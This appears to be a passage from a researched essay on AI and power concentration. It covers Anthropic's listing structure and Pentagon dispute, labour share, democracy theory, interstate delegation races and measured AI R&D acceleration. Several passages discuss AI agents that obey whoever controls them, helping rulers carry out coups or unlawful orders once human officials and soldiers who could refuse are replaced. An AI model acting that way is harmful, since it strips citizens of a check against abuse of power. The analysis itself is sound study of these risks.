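Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing show how few people may make such decisions. The company filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though its terms allow amendments.

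This arrangement could help the company resist investors who want it to put profit before safety. It also prevents investors from removing the founders if the founders misuse their power. The businesses and ministries that rely on Claude have no vote, and wouldn't have one under an ordinary share structure either. They can influence the company only by persuading a government to act or by threatening to leave, which works only if they have an alternative.

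### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, did leave Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In early March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers over dangers such as spying or sabotage. It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests it couldn't replace the model immediately.

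Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the designations rested on two different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". The judge found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

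In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use, among other things. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed. It rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had acted over a refused contract term, not over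 the company's support for AI regulation.

The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had gone further and suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of a vendor could be enough to justify exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Thayer defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control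 over lawful uses of a critical product.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September ruling stands in the meantime.

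Anthropic's restrictions constrained the military for a time, which confirms that a developer has power over its customers. The government's response shows that this power is limited when the customer is a state with alternatives. The invented country's ministry of social affairs would be in a weaker position, because it has only two suppliers and no caseworkers to take over in the meantime.

The dispute also affects who can refuse a government's orders. If agents replace officials and soldiers who could have refused, a supplier's restrictions might be one of the few remaining obstacles to abuse of power. But voters didn't choose the supplier, and a state that can exclude every company with such restrictions will end up with models without them.

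### Limiting suppliers' power

Open-weight models are the most direct remedy, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own computers. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a company with an open model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider, and that dominant platforms have previously used open-source software to strengthen their position. Customers also still depend on the developer for the next version. Vipra and Korinek add that open models are easier for malicious people to misuse.

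This remedy faces a security objection in the United States. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

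The worry resembles the appeals court's point about Claude. Whoever trains a model influences what it does, even after others download it. But if American companies had to give up Chinese models before good American ones were available, they would depend more on the three leading developers, who could then charge more. The two recommendations therefore need to go together. A ban confined to government work and critical systems would also reduce competition less than a general one.

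Interoperability rules would make it easier to change suppliers, for instance by requiring them to let customers move an agent's records, instructions and connections to another company's model. A firm that switched would still have to test its agent again, because the new model might negotiate differently. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, capable models from different developers kept very different shares of the surplus.

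Critical services could keep a second supplier ready. If each of two suppliers is out of action 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.01% of the time, which is 53 minutes a year instead of more than three and a half days. But if both run in the same cloud and that cloud fails 0.5% of the time, the service is down for almost two days a year. A hospital or ministry therefore needs to check what its suppliers depend on. A large bank can pay for a rarely used backup more easily than a small grower can.

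Antitrust authorities can block mergers between model developers or between cloud companies, and examine deals between developers and cloud companies. Akimitsu argues that they can do little about the most concentrated layers, which are mostly abroad or controlled by states. Courts cannot create a competitor to ASML, so governments would have to subsidise new factories or find other sources of supply, which takes years.

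Even where antitrust law applies, lawyers disagree about when to use it. Narechania and Sitaraman consider lawsuits too slow and would set rules in advance. These could forbid suppliers to discriminate between customers or to run businesses that compete with those customers. They also propose public providers of some services. Barnett (2026) objects in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that early intervention would punish harm that hasn't happened. He sees the deals between cloud companies and model developers as a sensible division of labour, in which the cloud companies supply money and computers and the developers supply expertise. Developers usually work with several cloud companies, which makes it harder for any one cloud company to shut out rivals.

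Barnett also recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones. They lost to Apple's iPhone and to phones running Google's Android, but a few large companies still control the market. Customers can benefit from such a change without becoming less dependent on the market's dominant companies.

Vipra and Korinek would regulate the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for price, quality and equal access. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for a technology whose direction even experts can't predict. They object less to measures that bring in more competitors, though they doubt that a government-funded developer would achieve much. Because prices are falling, price controls look like the least urgent part of the proposal. The case for equal access rules is stronger, because a supplier can favour its own agents or shut out a rival's even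 when its prices are low.

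## How automation weakens the leverage of workers and citizens

A model developer has power over a ministry because it can withdraw something the ministry needs. Workers and citizens have power over employers and governments for the same reason. Employers need people to do the work, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, but a refusal harms employers and governments much less if agents can do the same work. This can happen without any change in the law, and workers can keep the right to strike long after their strikes have stopped hurting the employer.

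Suppose the largest supermarket chain in the invented country loses $10 million each week its 200 buyers are on strike. The buyers want a pay rise that would cost the chain $4 million a year, so it makes sense to give in. Once agents can do nine tenths of the buying, a strike costs $1 million a week, and the chain can hold out for four weeks before it has lost as much as the pay rise would cost in a year. The chain gains this advantage without dismissing anyone, because the agents only need to be good enough to step in during a strike.

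Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken unions' leverage. People can also hold back an industry they consider harmful by refusing to work in it, but not if the industry can run on agents. The loss of leverage would be uneven. Nurses, electricians and the other workers whom Myerson calls caretakers would keep theirs until robots can replace them. The engineers who maintain a company's agents might even gain leverage, because a walkout by twenty of them could stop work that thousands of people used to do.

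### From wages to capital income

Automation also directly shifts income away from workers. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent pays the agent's supplier instead of the clerk and keeps any saving as profit. Economists track such shifts with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

Cheaper agents can lower or raise the labour share, depending on how readily firms swap workers for agents, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If agents become 10% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 20% more agents per worker, they spend 8% more on agents for every dollar of wages, and the labour share falls. If they use only 5% more, they spend 5.5% less, and the labour share rises. The elasticity is about 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Cheaper agents lower the labour share when the elasticity is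 above 1 and raise it when it is below 1.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves this result for a model economy with workers, AI and ordinary capital such as buildings. It also shows that more AI raises wages in this model as long as the elasticity is below 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income. If that share is one third, the threshold is 3, so at any elasticity between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income.

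In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour, so it rises if output per hour grows faster than the share falls. These estimates assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms use market power, Autor and Kausik expect it to pull wages down directly. Pricing agents that keep prices high would be an example of such market power.

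Averages can also hide large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three kinds of workers. In the model, wages grow faster than the economy for people who build AI or work alongside it, and at the same rate as the economy for workers whom AI neither replaces nor helps directly. Replaceable workers earn less than before, however few of them lose their jobs. Their wages depend on the price of the AI they compete with, so a clerk can't ask for much more than an agent would cost.

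How far a lower labour share concentrates income depends on who owns the capital. Suppose the richest tenth of a population earn 30% of all wages and own 70% of all capital. With a labour share of 60%, they receive

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

of national income. If the labour share falls to 50%, they receive 50%. If national income grows from 100 to 150 at the same time, everyone else's income still rises from 54 to 75. The other nine tenths are better off, but they have less influence over what the economy produces. If people owned capital in the same proportions as they earn wages, the fall in the labour share would leave the distribution of income unchanged. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, points out that unequal ownership doesn't directly produce much income inequality unless capital's share is high. In developed countries, that share has historically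 been between 20% and 40%.

### What the figures show

The American labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes that it was 63.9% in early 2000. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4% but hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation, so workers earned slightly more while owners' share of output grew.

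A second official measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, stood at 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The figure was 58% in 1980, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Slashdot's *The Big Money in Today's Economy Is Going To Capital, Not Labor* summarises. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits have meanwhile reached a record share. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* estimates that one percentage point of national income is about $300 billion, or nearly $2,000 per worker each year.

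Much of this decline in workers' share came before firms had any AI agents. Autor and Kausik list other explanations economists have proposed, including globalisation, more concentrated markets, weaker unions and an ageing population. The figures can't show how much AI has added to the decline.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI investment is speeding up the decline in labour's share of income. Spending on data centres is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing. Demand for labour falls because a given sum employs far fewer people in a data centre than in a factory or even a warehouse. Krugman expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. This effect doesn't require AI agents to replace any workers, and it would weaken if the building boom ended. He worries about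 the falling labour share partly because much of the income that moves from labour to capital goes to a small class of extremely wealthy people, who in his view already dominate American politics.

Most economists expect smaller changes. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but the main economic indicators to stay close to their trends. Some pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and others that power plants and data centres take years to build.

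These economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a share they last held in 1939. The forecasts predate most of 2026's advances in AI, so the economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. But even in that scenario, they expected more than half of adults to remain in the labour force, which would make workers hard to ignore.

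### Democracy as a concession

Governments have depended on their people in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence made states more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of democracy in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They treat democracy as a concession a ruling elite makes when the population threatens to revolt. The elite could offer money instead, but people can threaten a revolt only at exceptional moments, and they know the elite may stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is a more credible offer because it also lets people decide on taxes and spending in later years. The elite turns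 to repression if it would lose less that way than by sharing power.

Suppose the elite would lose 20 units by granting the vote, while refusing carries a 50% risk of strikes and unrest in which it would lose 60. The expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 60 = 30, so the elite does better to concede. Now suppose AI agents run the factories, the tax office and much of the police, so the elite would lose only 20 from the same unrest. The expected loss from refusing falls to 10, and the elite does better to refuse. More determined protesters wouldn't change this, because even if unrest were certain, the elite would lose no more by refusing than by conceding.

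Agents could also make some concessions cheaper. If agents let the state provide good health care and schooling at a cost of 5, the elite would still do better to provide these services than to risk a loss of 10. But people would then receive services rather than a share of power, and the elite could withdraw the services later.

Most rich countries are already democracies, so for them it matters more whether someone would take the vote away. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the rich back a coup when democracy taxes them heavily and they would lose little from a coup. A falling labour share could increase their tax burden, since a small group would hold more of the income that voters might want to tax. AI agents that obey whoever controls them could reduce what the rich would lose from a coup.

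Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is about what a leader needs to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs. A dictator with $1 billion to spend who depends on 100 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. A president with the same budget who depends on 10 million voters could give each only $100, so does better to spend the money on roads and schools that all of them use.

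If agents replaced most of a dictator's generals and officials, the dictator could buy the loyalty of the few who remained and neglect everyone else. An elected president would still need as many votes as before, because election law sets the requirement and it doesn't change when voters lose their jobs. Selectorate theory therefore gives more reason to worry about dictatorships than about democracies, as long as elections in those democracies still decide who governs.

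### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future of AI with today's rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Good schools benefit a government that relies on income tax much more than one that relies on oil, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Many governments that rely on oil neglect their people.

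Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentive wherever it replaces workers. They think the effect will be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to extract it and run the government. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

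Countries with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Omanis have hospitals because they could threaten to revolt, and AI agents could remove that kind of leverage.

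Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that oil may not be the cause. For example, a dictatorship might depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. They used statistical methods to compare each country with its own past, with data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to promote authoritarian rule.

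Andersen and Ross re-examined this analysis. The wider dispute is partly about timing. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and many governments took over income that foreign companies had kept. A resource curse that began only then could be hard to see in two centuries of data.

Established democracies seem to cope best with resource wealth. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its state investment fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

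Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive when its government needs its citizens' taxes less. It is weaker evidence about agents, because oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, police officers or judges. Oil income also tends to go straight to the state, while income from agents would go to companies first. A government that taxed those companies would depend on a few large taxpayers, as in the invented country, and might listen to them more than to its voters.

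### Orders that people can refuse

Even governments that don't depend on taxes have needed people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to close polling stations and police to arrest the opposition. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

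Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, so a government must avoid antagonising them or doing too much harm to the communities they come from. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders. Officials have a less overt form of this power, because they decide how to apply rules in individual cases. AI agents could remove both restraints, and better surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grows.

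Suppose an unlawful order requires 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The probability that all obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If agents do most of the work and the order requires only ten people, the probability rises to about 60%. In practice, soldiers watch each other, so one refusal can lead to many. A government can also often replace the first few who refuse, but an order that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

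Copies of one agent don't give the same protection against unlawful orders as a crowd of people, because their shared training tends to make nearly all of them obey or nearly all of them refuse. Whoever trains the model therefore decides which. In principle, training agents to refuse unlawful orders could make those orders harder to carry out, since an agent has no career or family to protect. But governments may prefer agents that don't refuse, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests.

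Elections and courts give people influence that doesn't depend on having a job. Governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote, even though they no longer work. A court can protect a benefit claimant who has nothing to offer the ministry. People who lost their jobs to AI agents could therefore still vote for a share of what the agents produce.

However, votes and judgments take effect only if someone acts on them. When a government loses an election, officials and soldiers start taking orders from its successor. If AI agents have replaced those officials and soldiers, the handover depends on whose instructions the agents follow. Pensioners' success is only partly reassuring, because they have always lived among working relatives who also expect to retire.

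### Sharing the income

The simplest response to a falling labour share is to tax capital and give the money to everyone. In the earlier example, a tax of about 13% on all capital income, shared equally, would bring the richest tenth's share of national income back from 50% to 46%. If the labour share fell to zero, the tax would have to be 40%. Many countries already have tax rates in this range, but the calculation assumes that owners neither move their capital abroad nor invest less.

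Trammell and Patel expect labour's share of income to go to zero, and call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". They want the tax to be global because owners can move capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines both claims and separates the assumptions behind them, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays the tax. A company taxed on its data centres might pass the cost on to its customers. It might also build less, which would lower wages in jobs where people and AI work together.

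The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were lukewarm about such measures. About 46% opposed a tax on computing power, while 37% favoured a universal basic income and 38% opposed it. They preferred retraining, which 72% supported. In the rapid scenario, they predicted that retraining would add about 2.8 million Americans to the labour force, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

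Retraining has only a modest effect on growth, but it also helps workers keep some leverage, because people with jobs can strike, while people who live on government payments have no labor to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution through the state shifts the problem instead of solving it, because the government gains leverage over citizens who depend on it for their income. This risk is a better reason to protect the payments well, for instance in a constitution, than to do without them.

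Broad ownership would reduce this dependence, because people would receive dividends as owners rather than as claimants. Autor and Kausik suggest that workers could use higher wages to buy a stake in capital, and cite Norway's fund as a model for public ownership. Workers who can be replaced may not get higher wages, so a government would probably have to give them shares. Shares also don't necessarily bring control, as the plans for Anthropic's stock-market listing show.

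### Keeping the power to refuse

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) suggest that data is something people could still withhold. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so a single journalist or researcher gets little for theirs, while companies that can collect and process it on a large scale take most of the value. They want the people who produce information to pool their rights and let a trusted organisation bargain with AI developers over payment and how the data may be used.

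For the plan to work, members have to stop developers from getting the same data elsewhere, and researchers need better ways to estimate how much a given set of data improves a model. Governments would also have to clarify or relax competition law so that members could bargain together. Vincent and colleagues consider regulation alone too slow and too exposed to the developers' political influence. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because the best models may stay ahead and using any model profitably takes capital.

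Bargaining over data would work best for people whose knowledge is new and hard to replace. Developers already have copies of much of the older material, and they increasingly train models in virtual environments, as Goldstein and Salib point out. The buyers at the supermarket chain have the most leverage before an agent has learned from their records, and almost none afterwards. A single payment would leave them with little, so they would need a contract that paid them for as long as the agent was in use.

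The most relevant proposal for limiting power inside the state is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites work by O'Keefe and others on designing agents to obey human laws. The paper itself proposes a way for courts to trace every agent's action to a responsible person. Agents would act through special corporations with identifiable human owners, and an action would count legally only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. A similar system in government could stop a minister from blaming an illegal arrest on an agent that nobody admits instructing.

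Neither measure helps much against a ruler who can rewrite the law or appoint the judges. An agent may also have to judge whether an order is lawful using only the facts its commander provides. A government that trains its own models can leave out the refusals, unless the legislature or the courts can inspect the models.

A less technical option is to reserve certain posts for people. A law could require human officers for arrests and the use of force, and human officials to count votes. This would preserve some of the chances to refuse orders, but it would make the state slower and more expensive to run, and a government that fears a faster rival may reject the idea for that reason.

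## How rivalry between states could widen a lead

A state acts more slowly when people make its important decisions than when AI agents do. Each government may therefore hand decisions to agents for fear of what a faster rival could do, and power within each state then moves to the few people who instruct the agents. Rivalry can also move power between states, since if growth keeps accelerating, a state that starts slightly ahead can end up with many times its rival's output. Either shift can happen without the other.

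### The choice each state faces

Suppose two rival states each decide whether officials or AI agents should make their military and economic decisions. If only one state delegates to agents, it gains 5 from acting faster and its rival loses 5. If both delegate, the speed advantages cancel out. A state that delegates also loses 3, whatever its rival does, because agents make mistakes that nobody has time to catch and fewer people are left who could refuse a bad order. Each cell of the table gives the state's own result first and its rival's second.

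| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps people in charge | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| State delegates | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If its rival keeps people in charge, a state gets 2 by delegating and 0 by not delegating. If its rival delegates, the state gets −3 by delegating and −5 by not delegating. Each state therefore does better to delegate, whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state has gained an advantage over the other, but fewer people now take part in decisions in both states.

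This result holds only if delegating has a downside that is smaller than both the gain from being faster and the loss from being slower. Otherwise, the game is a different one.

| Gain from being faster | Loss from being slower | Cost of delegating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma: both delegate and regret it |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Stag hunt: each keeps people in charge if it trusts the other to do so |
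| 5 | 2 | 3 | Chicken: each wants to delegate only if the other does not |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Neither delegates |
| 5 | 5 | −1 (a benefit) | Both delegate and are better off |

Two states probably face different games for different decisions. Agents that process customs forms may do little harm and help both sides. For the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the harm from a mistake could outweigh any gain in speed, so a state might keep people in charge even if its rival didn't. The dilemma is most plausible for decisions where a few minutes matter and mistakes are serious but survivable.

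Faster technological progress could put more decisions into this category. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what governments would need to do if progress became very rapid, describes the past century running ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

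The payoffs in the game must also be those of the people who decide. A president may see officials who can refuse orders as a nuisance, in which case delegating to AI agents benefits the president and harms only citizens. Such a president would delegate even without a rival, so a treaty with the rival would not remove the motive.

Two states that face the same choice year after year can restrain each other, much as sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. With the numbers in the first table, mutual restraint holds if each state values the next period at least 40% as much as the present one and would respond to a breach by delegating permanently. If a state notices only one breach in ten, the threshold rises to 87%. Restraint fails altogether if being faster for a single period gives one state a lead so large that the other can no longer respond.

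Caution can also become less common even if cautious countries never change their policies. If dangerous technologies speed up growth, the countries most willing to take risks grow fastest and make up more of the world economy.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual way for a lead to widen is for one country to grow faster than another. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up at little more than a third of its actual size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a lead could widen even if both countries follow the same path. In its toy model, a country's output at time *t* is

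e^(*t*^*n*),

where e is about 2.718 and *n* determines whether growth accelerates. One country is a unit of time ahead, so its output is e^((*t* + 1)^*n*), and the ratio between the two is

e^((*t* + 1)^*n* − *t*^*n*).

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = ½ (growth slows down) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| *n* = 1 (growth is steady) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| *n* = 2 (growth accelerates) | 2.7 | 20 | 148 | 1,097 |

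With *n* = 1, both countries grow by the same percentage in every period, so the ratio of their outputs never changes. With *n* = 2, the growth rate keeps rising, so the same delay puts the follower further and further behind. In this model, a lead in time becomes a larger lead in output only if growth keeps accelerating.

The model also implies that the lead shrinks again when the acceleration ends. If a follower reaches every level of output exactly one year after the leader, the leader's economy is 3% larger while both grow at 3% a year, and twice as large during a boom in which output doubles every year. When the leader's boom ends, the follower still has a year of boom left, after which the gap is back to 3%.

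To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use it while it lasts. It could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, shape international rules or occupy places that no country owns, such as the high seas and space. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and much of that land still adds to the country's power.

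### Is progress accelerating?

The best place to look for accelerating growth is AI research, where better models can help build the next ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect inside one leading developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions,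 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and counting that extra power reduces AI's share to less than half. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. A state with plenty of chips would then keep more of its advantage over one with equally good research agents but fewer chips.

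The toy model also needs continuing acceleration, which a single doubling of the pace does not provide. If progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that rate, the lead widens once and stops. Even that rate may be hard to sustain, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She estimates that researchers' work had to speed up four- to ninefold to double the pace of overall progress, because research is only one input. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed to maintain the doubled pace may already be about tenfold and would have to keep growing.

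She still takes seriously the possibility that the process could feed on itself, and her simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. One year of faster progress could be either a single jump or the start of a longer acceleration.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company and said people were still involved, though AI had automated some parts. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design,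 train and debug its successors. Such help can matter a great deal without speeding up the whole process, and an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. Still, the two statements are hard to reconcile fully unless something changed between October and late November.

Rapid progress in AI research would not automatically accelerate a country's output. Mathematics and computer simulation could speed up most, while drug trials and large physics experiments would still take time. Factories would also still need machines, power and permits. American output per hour is still growing only modestly, so the acceleration METR found has not yet produced anything like the toy model's growth in the wider economy.

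### The gap between the United States and China

The comparison with China matters more here than the one between Anthropic and Google, because a difference between two American companies does not widen the gap between states. China's best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public American ones, which is a short delay in the toy model. If a Chinese developer stays six months behind while progress on both sides doubles in speed, those six months will cover as much progress as a year did before.

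Unreleased models may make the American lead larger than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when one counts its internal models. The Chinese government might feel too safe if it looked only at released models, or fear the worst if it tried to imagine the hidden ones. Secrecy makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to escape because neither state can tell how advanced the other's models are.

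A state can also lead in models without leading in industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. One state could then have the best agents while its rival has the most factories, drones and ships.

### Pressure through chips and networks

A state that controls something other states need can gain power over them without growing faster than they do. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unequal dependence in trade can give the less dependent country political power over the other. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. Ending the trade would badly damage the small country's economy but only inconvenience its neighbour, so the neighbour can ask for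 political favours and expect to get them.

Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* connects this idea to later work on networks. Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that states can turn interdependence into a weapon when the central points of a global network lie within their jurisdiction. A state can deny its adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). States have used SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, in both ways. Iranian banks lost access to it in 2012, and the United States had been searching its records for terrorist financing since 2001.

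AI models that run in a foreign data centre could give the host state two kinds of power. It could order the developer to cut off another country's ministry, or demand to see what that ministry's agents had been working on. Control over chips mostly gives a state only the power to cut others off, because a chip that has been sold need not send any data back. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and China has similarly used its control of gallium to restrict exports.

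Threats are more effective in combination. In a 2026 model summarised by Akimitsu, Clayton and others study how a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to win concessions. Suppose a small country would lose 5 by giving in to a demand and 3 by losing access to foreign AI models. If that is the only threat, the country refuses. If the dominant state also threatens to withhold new chips and access to a payment network, adding losses of 1 and 2, the country would lose 6 by refusing, so it gives in.

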